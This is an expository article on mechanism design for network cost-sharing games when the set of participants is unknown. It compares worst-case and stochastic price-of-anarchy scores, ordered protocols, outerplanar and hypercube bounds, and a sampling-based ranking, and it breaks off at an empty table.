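# Competitive analysis and stochastic models for designing mechanisms with an unknown set of participants

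## The design problem and three ways to score a solution

Mechanism design, a field of economics and computer science, studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to a good joint result. A mechanism (in work on networks, a protocol) is a set of such rules, fixed in advance, that determines outcomes and payments from participants' choices or reports. Much of the classical theory assumes that the designer knows who the participants are but not what they prefer. Often, though, the designer does not know who will take part.

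Suppose an operator runs a data network in which customers connect to a central server, and every link that anyone uses costs money to build or rent. The operator has to publish a rule now for how customers who use the same link will split its cost. Customers will read the rule and choose routes that keep their own bills low, and their choices will determine which links somebody has to pay for. Next month a different set of customers may turn up, and the same rule will apply to them.

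Theorists judge such a rule in two ways. In the adversarial model, an opponent chooses the set of participants to make the rule look as bad as possible. In the stochastic model, the set is a random draw from a probability distribution, and theorists look for a good average result.

*Designing Networks with Good Equilibria under Uncertainty* (Christodoulou and Sgouritsa, 2015) defines the operator's problem on a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each link e has a cost c_e of zero or more. One point is the root (the server), and each player starts at some other point and picks a path to the root. The total cost of an outcome is the sum of c_e over all links that at least one player uses, each counted once. The lowest possible total is the cost of the minimum Steiner tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all the players to the root, possibly through points with no players.

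The billing rule must meet three conditions. Payments for a link must add up exactly to its cost (budget balance). The charges on a link may depend only on who uses that link (separability). And every game that the rule creates must have at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Without separability, the charge on one link could depend on traffic everywhere else, and the operator could solve the problem by fining every departure from the cheapest tree. *Coordination Mechanisms*, by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, imposes the same restriction on machines that schedule jobs, and for the same reason. Without it, a central authority could enforce the best allocation and there would be no game left.

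### Why the billing rule matters

A game can have several equilibria, some much worse than others. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed measuring how much selfish choices raise the cost by the price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. A value of 1 means that selfish choices do not raise the cost.

The obvious billing rule, which splits each link's cost equally among its users, can do very badly by this measure. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, give an example in which k users all want to get from the same start to the same end, and can use either of two parallel links, one costing 1 and the other costing k. If everybody is on the expensive link, each user pays k/k = 1. A user who moves alone to the cheap link must pay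 its whole cost, which is also 1, and so gains nothing by moving. The group can therefore stay on the expensive link and pay k for a connection that it could have had for 1, so the price of anarchy is k. Roughgarden, in *Optimal Protocol Design in Networks with Selfish Users*, removes the tie by setting the cheap link's cost slightly above 1, so that a user who moved alone would pay more.

Everyone using the cheap link and paying 1/k each is also an equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues were mainly interested in good equilibria like this one. They define the price of stability as the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal cost, and they regard it as the natural measure when a protocol proposes a path to each user and users only decide whether to defect. An operator who only publishes a tariff cannot propose paths, so planning for the worst equilibrium is safer.

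Under an ordered protocol, the operator ranks all potential users once instead of splitting costs equally. On each link, the highest-ranked user present pays the full cost and the others pay nothing. In the two-link network, the top-ranked user pays in full on either link, so they choose the one that costs 1. The next user would pay nothing on that link and k on the other, so they join the first, as does every user after them. The only equilibrium has everyone on the cheap link, and the price of anarchy falls from k to 1. Roughgarden observes that ordered protocols always have a single equilibrium, apart from ties, so users can't get stuck in a worse one.

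This is less fair, since one user pays for everything and the other k − 1 users pay nothing. Roughgarden treats fairness as negotiable, but not budget balance, separability or the existence of an equilibrium. A regulator might well disagree about which of these properties are negotiable.

Ranking the users does not help in every network. In another example from Anshelevich and colleagues, links are one-way, user i can buy a private path for 1/i, and all k users could share a common path that costs a little more than 1. Under equal shares, the users abandon the common path one after another until each is on a private path, at a total cost of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, roughly the natural logarithm of k. An ordered protocol does no better, because whoever ranks highest on the common path must pay for all of it, and every private path is cheaper.

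### What the designer knows

With two links, any ranking works, so the operator needs no information to write a good rule. In larger networks, the choice of ranking matters, and so does what the operator knows when choosing it.

In *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria*, Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant began the systematic study of which billing rule is best, considering two levels of designer knowledge. An omniscient designer knows the network, its costs and the exact set of users. An oblivious designer knows none of this, so each link must split its cost based only on who is using it. (The older papers say "non-uniform" for omniscient and "uniform" for oblivious.) Christodoulou and Sgouritsa added a level between the two, the universal designer, who knows the network and its costs but not who will connect. Later papers, including *Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing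 Games* (2020), call such a mechanism resource-aware.

A universal designer can look at the map before ranking users, for instance by their distance from the root. An oblivious designer has to fix the ranking first, so an adversary can then construct a map on which that ranking fails. In the network game with a single root, a designer with full knowledge can achieve a price of anarchy of 2, while an oblivious designer cannot prevent it from growing with the logarithm of the number of users. The benefit of knowing only the map depends on the map.

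*Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games* places the omniscient and oblivious cases at opposite ends of a spectrum. It treats omniscience as suited to a very static or centralised system, in which every link always has current information on the users and the network, and obliviousness as very pessimistic. That seems right for the operator above, whose cables stay put while customers come and go. In *Improved Price of Anarchy via Predictions*, Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues (2022) object to the middle level as well. They argue that, because operators hold large records of past demand, assuming the designer knows nothing about the coming users is as unrealistic as assuming the designer knows everything. This is a reason to give the designer either a probability distribution or a forecast.

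### Three scores for one mechanism

Fix a mechanism and a network. For each possible set S of participants, let C(S) be the cost of the worst equilibrium when exactly the members of S take part, and let OPT(S) be the lowest possible cost of serving them. The designer has to reduce these pairs, one for each S, to a single number.

Christodoulou and colleagues divide the operator's cost C(S) by OPT(S) because, in general, no single mechanism minimises the cost of the worst equilibrium in every possible game. A rule that is ideal for one set of participants will be poor for another, and the ratio puts easy and hard sets on a common scale. They also insist that the benchmark be the absolute optimum. If a mechanism slows machines down to discourage crowding, its cost is still compared with the optimum for the machines at their original speeds.

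The idea comes from online algorithms, which must handle requests one at a time without knowing the later ones. The competitive ratio of such an algorithm is the worst ratio, over all inputs, between its result and the best result possible in hindsight. Christodoulou and colleagues compare the competitive ratio, which measures the loss from lack of information, with the price of anarchy, which measures the loss from lack of coordination. When a designer fixes a rule before knowing the participants, C(S)/OPT(S) includes both losses, and we cannot tell from the ratio alone how much each contributes.

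The three common ways to combine the pairs can give very different scores. For example, suppose only two sets can occur, each with probability one half. The optimal cost is 1 for the first set and 100 for the second, and the mechanism's costs are 10 and 100.

| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | max over S of C(S) / OPT(S) | 10 |
| Ratio of expectations | E[C(S)] / E[OPT(S)] | about 1.09 |
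| Expected ratio | E[C(S) / OPT(S)] | 5.5 |

The mechanism's cost is 10 times the optimum for the first set and equal to the optimum for the second, so the worst-case ratio is 10. Its expected cost is (10 + 100)/2 = 55 and the expected optimum is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, so the ratio of expected costs is about 1.09. The expected ratio is the average of 10 and 1, which is 5.5.

The gap arises because the two averages weight the sets differently. The expected ratio weights each individual ratio C(S)/OPT(S) by the probability of S, while the ratio of expectations weights it in proportion to that probability times OPT(S). In the example, the ratio of expectations gives the cheap set a weight of 1/101 and the expensive one 100/101, so a tenfold overcharge on the cheap set barely affects it. If the mechanism instead cost 1 on the cheap set and 1,000 on the expensive one, the worst-case ratio would still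 be 10 and the expected ratio still 5.5, but the ratio of expectations would rise to about 9.9.

Since both probabilistic scores are averages of the same ratios, neither can exceed the worst-case ratio. A bound that holds for every possible set therefore also holds for any distribution, but a good average doesn't guarantee a good ratio for a particular set. Which average to use depends on whose loss matters. The ratio of expectations suits an operator who runs the network for many independent months and pays the total bill, because total cost divided by total optimal cost settles near it. But that score can be good even when a small group of customers keeps getting a poor deal in cheap months.

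Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio*, show that the two averages can differ widely. They study a decision-maker who opens boxes one by one and must take or refuse each prize immediately, knowing only the distributions in advance. Here the aim is to gain value, so a ratio close to 1 is good and a ratio close to 0 is bad. In one of their examples, with the free parameter set to one percent, the first box holds 1 for certain, and the second holds 102 with probability one percent and otherwise nothing. A standard rule accepts the first prize worth at least half the expected maximum, a threshold of 1.005, so it refuses the sure prize. Its expected gain is 1.02 against an expected best of 2.01, a ratio of about one half. But the decision-maker gets nothing in 99 cases out of 100, so the expected ratio is only 0.01.

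The reverse failure is just as easy to produce. Suppose the second box holds 10,000 with probability one percent and next to nothing otherwise. A rule that always takes the sure 1 has an expected ratio of about 0.99, because the sure 1 is nearly always the larger prize. Its ratio of expectations is below 0.01, because the rare large prize makes up almost all of the expected maximum.

Ezra and colleagues prove a link between the scores of the best possible rules, rather than between the scores of any given rule. In their family of problems, the best achievable ratio of expectations is at least 1/68 of the best achievable expected ratio, and no such constant exists in the other direction. Their theorem is about selecting prizes, so it cannot be used to convert between scores in a cost-sharing game.

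Christodoulou and Sgouritsa use "price of anarchy" for both the worst-case ratio in their adversarial model and the ratio of expectations in their stochastic model. If one theorem gives a logarithmic ratio and another gives a constant, the second mechanism is not necessarily better, since a single mechanism can have a ratio of 10 on one score and 1.09 on another, as above. Mechanisms can be safely compared when they are evaluated with the same score and the same benchmark. Some authors replace OPT(S) with a weaker benchmark, which improves the ratio without changing the mechanism.

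### Who moves first

All these scores depend on an order of moves. In the adversarial model, the designer studies the network and publishes the rule. An adversary who knows the rule then chooses the number of players and their locations. Finally, the players choose their paths, and the analyst scores the worst equilibrium they could reach. In the stochastic model, S is instead drawn at random from a distribution Π that the designer knows when writing the rule. A common special case is independent activation, in which each potential participant i appears with probability p_i, independently of the others.

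The stochastic model still has an adversarial element. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa define the stochastic price of anarchy for a class of networks by taking the worst network in the class and the worst distribution on it. A constant bound under this definition therefore holds for every choice of activation probabilities.

The designer is protected because the adversary must announce Π first and the rule may depend on it. If the adversary could read the rule before choosing Π, they would put all the probability on the worst set of participants. Both expectations would then reduce to one term, and the ratio of expectations would equal the worst-case ratio. Independent activation would not prevent this, since probabilities of 0 and 1 are enough to single out one set. When Π is announced first, however, putting all the probability on one set lets the designer know exactly who will participate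 before choosing the rule.

### Where the two traditions come from

The worst-case tradition grew out of computer science. Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, studied how to keep a list in good order when fetching the i-th item takes i steps. Most earlier analysts had assumed independent requests with fixed probabilities. On that assumption, the transpose rule, which swaps a requested item with the one before it, looked better than moving the item to the front. But Sleator and Tarjan report tests on real data in which transpose did poorly and move-to-front did well, probably because real requests tend to come in clusters. They dropped the probabilities and proved that move-to-front stays within a factor of 2 of any other rule on any sequence, even a rule that can use the whole sequence in advance. Worst-case ratios came to games in 1999 with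 the price of anarchy. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati then asked how designers could improve that ratio by fixing each machine's scheduling policy before an adversary picks the jobs. They kept the number of players fixed and left the case of an unknown number open.

The stochastic tradition comes from operations research, where the study of random points in the plane goes back to Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley in 1959. Amedeo Odoni first posed the problem of planning for a random subset of customers, thinking of postal carriers who walk a fixed route and skip the houses that have no mail. Jaillet (1988), in *A Priori Solution of a Traveling Salesman Problem*, developed the theory for a single tour, and Bertsimas, Jaillet and Odoni (1990), in *A Priori Optimization*, extended it to trees, vehicle fleets and depot locations. These researchers choose the plan that minimises the sum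 of p(S)L(S) over all S, where p(S) is the probability that exactly the customers in S need a visit and L(S) is the length of the fixed plan once the carrier has skipped everyone else. They then compare this sum with the expected cost of planning afresh every day. Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that the most desirable property would be closeness to the optimum for every S, and that closeness in expectation is a less restrictive demand. Unlike the network operator's customers, theirs have no routes to choose and no bills to avoid, so any gap between the fixed plan and the daily optimum comes from the planning, not from selfish behaviour.

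## Worst-case proofs for sharing the cost of a network

Theorists call the operator's problem, in which every customer needs a path to the same server, the multicast game. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa studied how much a map of the network can help the operator. On ring-like networks, one well-chosen ranking of the potential players keeps the cost within a constant factor of the optimum, whoever connects. On some very large and very artificial networks, however, the map barely helps. The ratio of the cost to the optimum there grows with the logarithm of k, the number of players, under every billing rule, and the operator could achieve the same growth with a ranking chosen without the map.

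### Which billing rules always have an equilibrium

The billing rule must be budget-balanced and separable, and it must guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa call this last condition stability and require it for every graph.

A cost-sharing rule can treat players unequally by giving each a weight and splitting every link's cost in proportion to the weights. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) points out that such proportional rules do not guarantee an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues had already proved that the only budget-balanced rules that guarantee one in all cost-sharing games are the generalized weighted Shapley rules.

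Each rule in this family divides the cost of a link as if its users arrived one at a time in random order. The first to arrive makes the link necessary and the others add nothing to its cost, so each player's share is c_e times their chance of arriving first. If all orders are equally likely, the users split the cost equally. If one order is certain, the rule is an ordered protocol. In between, the operator can sort players into ranked groups, charge only the highest group present on a link, and give the members of a group unequal odds of arriving first.

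Within a group, the exact formula uses a function f that assigns a positive number to every non-empty set of players and grows as the set grows, with f = 0 for the empty set. When the players in S use link e, player i pays

ξ_e(i, S) = c_e · [f(S) − f(S without i)] / f(i).

The operator chooses f for single players, and budget balance then fixes it for larger sets. Suppose three players have the values 2, 2 and 1. For the shares to add up, f must be 3 for the two players with value 2, 7/3 for each of the other pairs, and 19/6 for all three. On a link that costs 12, the three pay 5, 5 and 2. A proportional split would charge them 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4. (Christodoulou and Sgouritsa first introduce the family with proportional shares, which are exact only for two users or equal weights. Their proofs use the formula above.)

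This small difference is enough to guarantee an equilibrium. The proof uses the sum of c_e · f(S_e) over all links, where S_e is the set of players on link e. When player i joins a link, the sum rises by f(i) times what i pays there, and when i leaves a link, it falls by f(i) times what i was paying. So whenever a player switches to a cheaper path, the sum falls. Since there are only finitely many ways to choose paths, players who make such switches one at a time must eventually reach a point where no one can switch to a cheaper path, which is an equilibrium. With several groups, the argument applies to each in turn, from the highest down, because lower groups never affect what higher ones pay.

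Economists call a game with such a falling total a potential game. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues showed that, whatever the cost functions, a rule that guarantees an equilibrium in every game must produce potential games, even if the operator gives up budget balance. The marginal contribution rule, which gives up budget balance, charges each player only what their presence adds to the total cost. The cheapest outcome is then always an equilibrium, but when two or more players share a link with a fixed price, no player's presence adds to the cost, so the operator collects nothing for that link.

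The characterisation allows a single proof to cover every stable billing rule. It applies directly only to rules under which doubling a link's cost doubles every share of it, but Chen and colleagues also showed that any other stable rule has a counterpart of this kind whose price of anarchy is no higher. To show that no stable rule does well on a particular network, Christodoulou and Sgouritsa therefore need to prove this only for the generalized weighted Shapley family.

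This narrows the meaning of "every rule". An operator with one fixed map may not need a tariff that also has equilibria on all other maps, or one that treats equally expensive links alike. A tariff that ranks customers differently on the northern and southern cables is outside the family, so the lower bound does not cover it, even though it might have equilibria on that particular network.

Rankings are the simplest rules in the family, but not always the best. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa describe a network with four potential players at the corners of a square. Under any ranking, and also under equal splitting, some set of three players can end up with a network that costs 5 when 4 would do. The operator can avoid this with a mixed rule that puts two corners in a higher group and two in a lower one, and splits costs equally within each group. Every equilibrium is then optimal, whichever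 players turn up. But Chen and colleagues found that rankings are essentially the best choice for an operator without a map of the network.

### Why a ranking produces the greedy algorithm

Under an ordered protocol, lower-ranked players never change a higher-ranked player's bill, so we can work out the equilibrium from the top of the ranking down. The top-ranked player pays the full price of every link they use, so they take the cheapest path to the root. The next player uses those links for free and pays the full price of any others, so they take the cheapest path to any point on the top player's path. Each later player likewise takes the cheapest path to the network that higher-ranked players have paid for.

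The greedy algorithm for the online Steiner tree problem works the same way. In that problem, points arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must connect each one immediately. The greedy algorithm buys the cheapest connection to the existing network. The players in the multicast game all choose at the same time, but a player's rank has the same effect as an arrival time.

Imase and Waxman (1989), in *Dynamic Steiner Tree Problem*, introduced the online problem to study multipoint connections in communications networks. They showed that the greedy algorithm stays within a factor of O(log k) of the optimum for every order of arrival. A slightly simplified version of their proof follows.

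The cheapest tree connecting all the players and the root costs OPT, so a walk around it that uses each link twice and returns to its start costs 2·OPT. For any j players, the walk passes all of them and the root, and these j + 1 points divide it into j + 1 stretches. At least one stretch costs no more than 2·OPT/(j + 1). The root ranks above every player, so the lower-ranked end of that stretch is a player. That player could have joined the other end for the cost of the stretch, so they pay no more than that. Therefore, among any j players, at least one pays 2·OPT/(j + 1) or less.

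Now apply this to the j players with the largest bills. The smallest of those bills, which is the j-th largest in the whole game, is at most 2·OPT/(j + 1). Adding up over all j gives

total cost ≤ 2·OPT · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k + 1)),

which is roughly 2 ln k times the optimum. For a thousand players the factor is about 13, and for a million it is about 27. The argument needs links that work in both directions at the same price, since the lower-ranked player may be at either end of the cheap stretch.

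An operator who knows nothing about the network can therefore pick any ranking and guarantee a logarithmic ratio. This is already much safer than equal splitting, under which a thousand players can pay a thousand times as much as necessary.

An online algorithm can't do better than greedy if it has to leave existing routes alone. Imase and Waxman proved that no such algorithm can guarantee a ratio below ½ log n for n points, but that a constant ratio is possible if the algorithm may rearrange some routes. Long, Mahabadi and colleagues, in *Online Steiner Forest with Recourse*, trace how later researchers reduced the amount of rearrangement, until Gu, Gupta and Kumar showed that swapping a single link per arrival is enough for a constant ratio. The logarithm therefore seems to come from committing too early, to connections in the online algorithm and to a ranking in the operator's billing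 rule.

An operator who knows exactly who will connect can choose the ranking accordingly. The player nearest to the root goes first, and each later place goes to the player nearest to the points already connected. With this ranking, the greedy choices follow Prim's algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest tree that connects the players and the root using only direct routes between them. That tree costs at most twice as much as the minimum Steiner tree, which gives Chen and colleagues a constant bound for the omniscient designer.

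When customers want to connect in pairs, with no common root, the best known bound on the greedy algorithm's competitive ratio is of order log² n. Long and colleagues call its true ratio a prominent open problem. Berman and Coulston found an algorithm for pairs that achieves a ratio of order log n, but it is not greedy, so a ranking of the players would not reproduce it.

### Nine points on a line

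A small example shows the effect of the ranking. Nine points, numbered 0 to 8, lie on a line, with the root at 0 and one player at each of the other points. A link of cost 1 joins each point to the next. Longer direct links span the whole line (0 to 8), each half (0 to 4 and 4 to 8) and each quarter, and each costs as much as the distance it spans.

Suppose the operator's ranking is 8, 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. Player 8 pays 8 for a direct link to the root. Player 4 is now halfway between two connected points and pays 4 for a direct link to either. Players 2 and 6 pay 2 each, and the four players at odd-numbered points pay 1 each. The total is 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 20. If the operator instead ranks the players from left to right, each pays 1 to reach the previous point, and the total is the optimal 8.

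| Player at point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill under the ranking 8, 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Bill under the ranking 1, 2, 3, … , 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Player 8 could also have followed the line at the same cost of 8, and all the others would then have paid nothing. But the price of anarchy is measured at the worst equilibrium, and making the direct links slightly cheaper would remove the tie anyway.

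The loss grows slowly with the length of the line. Each time the line doubles, the bad ranking adds one more wave of players, which costs half the length of the line. With k = 2^r players, the ratio is 1 + r/2, which is 2.5 for eight players and 6 for 1,024.

An oblivious operator can't avoid this, because they rank customers by name without knowing where any of them will be. An adversary who has read the ranking puts the top name at point 8, the next at point 4, and so on. An operator with the map ranks locations instead. On this line, ranking them from left to right is optimal for every subset of customers. Each customer pays at most the distance back to the previous one, and these distances add up to the distance from the root to the farthest customer. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa look at another network known to be bad for greedy, where ranking points by their distance from the root is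 enough.

### Rings and outerplanar networks

These rankings suit particular networks. To get a theorem for a whole class, Christodoulou and Sgouritsa turn to outerplanar graphs, which can be drawn with no links crossing and every point on the outer boundary. A ring is outerplanar, even with shortcuts across it that don't cross each other, but a street grid with a junction in the middle is not. The operator starts at the root, goes once round the outer boundary and ranks the points in the order they come. If the boundary is not a single loop, the operator can complete it with imaginary links of infinite cost, which nobody will use.

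On a plain ring, this ranking has a price of anarchy of at most 2. The cheapest network for any set of players is the ring with one gap left out, which forms two arms from the root. Along the clockwise arm, each player comes just after their neighbour on the root's side and pays at most the distance to that neighbour, so together these players pay at most the cost of the arm. On the other arm, the ranking begins at the far end. The first player there can always connect straight to the root along the arm, so they pay at most its full cost. Each of the others pays at most the distance to the player before them, which again adds up to at most the cost of the arm. The total is therefore at most the cost of the clockwise arm plus twice the cost of the other, which is no more than twice the cost of the cheapest network.

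Some networks come very close to the factor of 2. In one example, a ring has eight links that cost 1 each, its points are numbered clockwise from the root at 0, and players turn up at points 4, 5, 6 and 7. Player 4 is the highest-ranked and is four links from the root either way, so they may connect through 3, 2 and 1. The other three then pay 1 each, and the total is 7. If player 4 had connected through 5, 6 and 7 instead, the whole network would have cost 4. On longer rings with the same arrangement, the ratio of these two costs gets arbitrarily close to 2.

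For outerplanar graphs in general, the bound is 8. The proof uses the shortcuts in the cheapest tree to divide the outer loop into smaller rings. In each small ring, the highest-ranked active player acts as a local root, and the argument for rings bounds everyone else's bills by twice the cost of the part of the tree in that ring. No link of the tree lies in more than two rings, so these bills total at most 4·OPT. The local roots must also connect to each other. Each can reach the previous one along the outer loop, and a similar count bounds the total cost of these paths by another 4·OPT.

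The nine-point line with its nested direct links is outerplanar, because all the direct links can be drawn as arches above it. On outerplanar networks, therefore, an oblivious operator cannot stop the ratio from growing with log k, while an operator who has seen the network can keep it at or below 8. The tour still works well in the "wrong" direction. If it crosses the long arch first, player 8 ranks first and pays 8, and the other seven pay at most 1 each. The total is then at most 15, which is less than twice the optimum.

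Eight is only an upper bound, and the proof uses loose estimates in several places, so the true constant for this ranking may well be smaller.

### Why every ranking fails in a large hypercube

Christodoulou and Sgouritsa use hypercubes to prove that an operator with a map can't always find a good ranking, however ingenious the operator is. An n-dimensional hypercube has one point for every string of n zeros and ones, and a link between any two points whose strings differ in exactly one place. The distance between two points is the number of places in which their strings differ.

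A path of 2^r links is a zig-zag if its midpoint ranks below both of its ends, the midpoint of each half ranks below both ends of that half, and so on down to single links. On the nine-point line, the expensive ranking makes the whole line a zig-zag. The theorem is that for every r there is a dimension n at which every ranking of the hypercube's points contains a zig-zag of 2^r links. This zig-zag also preserves distances, meaning the hypercube has no shorter route between any two points on the zig-zag. So whatever ranking the operator chooses, the adversary can find a path on which it performs badly.

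For r = 1 this is obvious, because the lowest-ranked point in the hypercube and any two of its neighbours form a path of two links with the lowest rank in the middle. It is harder to get the pattern at several scales at once. The proof does this with Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that studies the patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure.

A point is odd if its string contains an odd number of ones and even otherwise. Every link joins an odd point to an even point. A link is blue if its odd point ranks higher and red if its even point does.

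The next step is to build a copy of a smaller hypercube inside the large one by writing 01 for each 0 and 10 for each 1, with the remaining digits held fixed. Two neighbours in the smaller hypercube become strings that differ in two places, so there is a point between them. At this point, the changed pair reads 11 in one version of the construction and 00 in another. The in-between points are all even in one version and all odd in the other. If every link in both versions is blue, odd points rank above their even neighbours, so in the version with even in-between points, each of them ranks below the points on either side. If every link is red, the same is true in the version with odd in-between points.

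The remaining step uses Ramsey's theorem to find a place where all the links have the same colour. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa look only at links between strings with 4m − 1 ones and strings with 4m ones, where m is the dimension of the smaller hypercube. Such a link is identified by the 4m positions that contain the ones and the changing digit, and by the number of ones before the changing digit. Each choice of 4m positions therefore has a pattern of 4m colours, one for each possible count. Because there are only finitely many patterns, Ramsey's theorem guarantees that if n is large enough, there is a set of 6m positions in which every choice of 4m has the same pattern. Within that set, the colour of a link depends only on the count, and at least half of the counts must share a colour. They insert fixed ones between the digits so that only those counts occur.

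Each link of the smaller hypercube now corresponds to a path of two links whose midpoint ranks lowest. The proof sets the midpoints aside and repeats the argument on the smaller hypercube. After r rounds, one link is left, and unfolding it gives a path of 2^r links with the zig-zag pattern at every scale. Since each round doubles distances, the two ends of the path differ in exactly 2^r places, so no shorter path connects them.

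To make the equilibrium on this path expensive, the proof adds a root and some direct links. Each point of the hypercube gets a link to the root that costs 2k, and each pair of points whose distance is a power of two gets a direct link that costs slightly less than that distance. The adversary activates every other point of the zig-zag, which makes k = 2^(r−1) + 1 players. The top-ranked player buys a link to the root, and every other player takes a direct link to one end of the stretch whose midpoint they occupy, just as on the nine-point line. With r = 10 there are 513 players, and this equilibrium costs about 6,600. Following the path and buying one link to the root would cost 1,024 + 1,026 = 2,050, so the ratio is about 3.2. The ratio grows in proportion to r, and therefore to log k.

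### From rankings to every billing rule

The zig-zag argument depends on a clear ranking of the players, but other rules in the Shapley family treat some players more or less equally. To handle these rules, Christodoulou and Sgouritsa give the adversary a choice of players at each location. They attach a huge number of potential players to every point of the hypercube through links that cost nothing. They also add a more expensive link from each point to the root, costing k²/3, next to the one that costs 2k.

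Suppose that at some point of the hypercube at least k of these players belong to the same group and have almost the same value of f. The rule then divides costs almost equally among them, and none of them pays more than 6/k of the cost of any link. The adversary activates only k such players. If they all use the expensive link to the root, each pays at most (6/k)·(k²/3) = 2k, and a player who moved alone to the cheaper link would also pay 2k. No player gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium, and it costs k/6 times the optimum. It is essentially the known bad equilibrium for two parallel links under equal splitting.

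If no point has such a cluster, the players' values must be widely spread. The proof then uses Hall's theorem, a standard result on matching, to pick one player at each point so that any two either belong to different groups or have values that differ by a factor of at least 8k + 1. When these players share a link, one pays nearly all of its cost and the rest together pay less than 1/(8k) of it. This is close enough to a ranking for the zig-zag theorem to apply, and the adversary activates the players along the path the theorem provides.

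Chen and colleagues had also divided rules into near-equal and near-ranked for oblivious designers. Their adversary had an easier task because it could see which kind of rule the designer had chosen and then build a network to defeat it. When the designer knows the map, the adversary must build the network before the designer chooses a rule, so the same network must defeat both kinds. This is why the network needs the copies and the duplicate root links.

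Therefore, no universal protocol can guarantee a price of anarchy that grows more slowly than log k on every network. Any ranking achieves O(log k), so the bound is tight up to a constant factor, and on these networks the map improves the guarantee by at most that constant.

### Between rings and giant hypercubes

The lower bound shows that bad networks exist, but the ones in the proof are too large to build. Each round of the argument needs a hypercube big enough for Ramsey's theorem to produce the next one, and the known bounds on such sizes are towers of exponentials. The k in log k is the number of players who turn up, and even a modest k requires a network with far more points than anyone could build. Much smaller networks may also defeat every rule, but the proof gives no evidence either way.

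It also depends on an adversary who knows the ranking and can activate exactly the players along one path. When players are activated independently with known probabilities, Christodoulou and Sgouritsa get a constant ratio on every network, including hypercubes.

Most real networks are somewhere in between, since a city's cables are unlikely to be outerplanar and certainly don't contain a high-dimensional hypercube. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa left open which networks allow a constant ratio in the adversarial model and what structural property would be enough. One possible approach is to use a universal tour, which is a fixed tour of all the points that stays short when restricted to any subset. The proof for rings uses the fact that a player pays at most the distance to the player ranked just before, so a universal tour also gives a good ranking.

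Little seems to have changed since the Christodoulou and Sgouritsa paper appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Computing* in 2019. *Resource-Aware Cost-Sharing Mechanisms with Priors* (Gkatzelis, Pountourakis and Sgouritsa, 2021) lists the same two worst-case results for links with fixed costs: knowing the map helps on outerplanar graphs, but there is no comparable gain on graphs in general. By then, researchers had mostly turned to links whose cost depends on how many people use them.

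*Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games* covers multicast games in which a link's cost rises with the number of users, but each extra user adds no more than the one before. In these games, a budget-balanced rule that knows the map can do no better than a ratio proportional to the number of players n. If the operator may charge more than a link costs, to steer players away from it, the ratio still grows at least with the square root of n. Both bounds are much worse than a logarithmic loss, which is the most that fixed link costs can cause. The results are far better when all players share the same start as well as the same destination. On any network of one-way links without cycles, a rule with overcharging then achieves a ratio only slightly above 2, and only slightly above 1 if at least two players take part. The difficulty of multicast games therefore seems to come largely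 from not knowing where the players will start.

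## Average-case proofs for the same network game

Christodoulou and Sgouritsa prove that if customers are random rather than chosen by an adversary, with each point v of the network active independently with probability p_v, a suitable ranking keeps the ratio of expectations bounded by a constant on every network. The constant is 6.78 if the operator may pick the ranking at random, and 16 if the operator must compute a single ranking in reasonable time without randomness.

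Here, only the operator is uncertain about who will turn up. The customers who turn up know who else is there and choose their paths accordingly, as in the adversarial version. Games behave differently when the customers are uncertain too.

### Reading a ranking off a sample

The operator starts by drawing one random set of customers, R, from the same distribution that will later produce the real ones. The rest of the protocol turns this sample into a ranking of every point in the network:

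1. Build a cheap tree that connects the points in R to the root.
2. Attach every other point to the nearest point on that tree, by a shortest path.
3. Walk all the way round the resulting tree from the root, crossing each link twice, and rank the points in the order in which the walk first reaches them.

The operator uses the tree only to determine the ranking, which it publishes as an ordered protocol. Nobody builds the tree, so it costs nothing, and customers can ignore it when they choose their paths.

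The walk tends to put points that are close together in the tree close together in the ranking, so whoever turns up is likely to find somebody nearby just ahead of them. Ranking the sampled customers first and everybody else after them might seem simpler, but it would rely on the sampled customers to pay for links, and many of them may be absent when the real game is played and so pay for none.

The operator doesn't need to know the probabilities. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa allow a "black-box" version in which the operator can only draw samples, and the protocol uses just one. A list of last month's customers would serve as the sample if the probabilities have not changed since.

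### A network with five points

Suppose a network has a root t and four possible customers at points a, b, c and d. Links of cost 1 join t to a, a to b, b to c and c to d, and a link of cost 3 joins t to d. Each customer is independently active with probability one half, so all 16 possible sets of active customers are equally likely.

Suppose the sample contains only d. The cheapest tree for this sample is the direct link from t to d, since going along the line would cost 4. The operator attaches c to d and a to t, each at distance 1. Point b is at distance 2 from both t and d, and the operator happens to attach it to d. A walk from the root can then reach the points in the order d, c, b, a.

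If all four customers turn up, d ranks first and pays 3 for the direct link. Customer c pays 1 to reach d, b pays 1 to reach c, and a pays 1 to reach the root. The total is 6, while the line alone would have connected everyone for 4.

A luckier sample contains b and d. The cheapest tree is now the whole line, which passes through every point, and the walk gives the ranking a, b, c, d. Under this ranking, the equilibrium cost is optimal for each of the 16 sets.

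| Sample | Ranking | Cost if all four connect | Expected cost | Expected cost divided by expected optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
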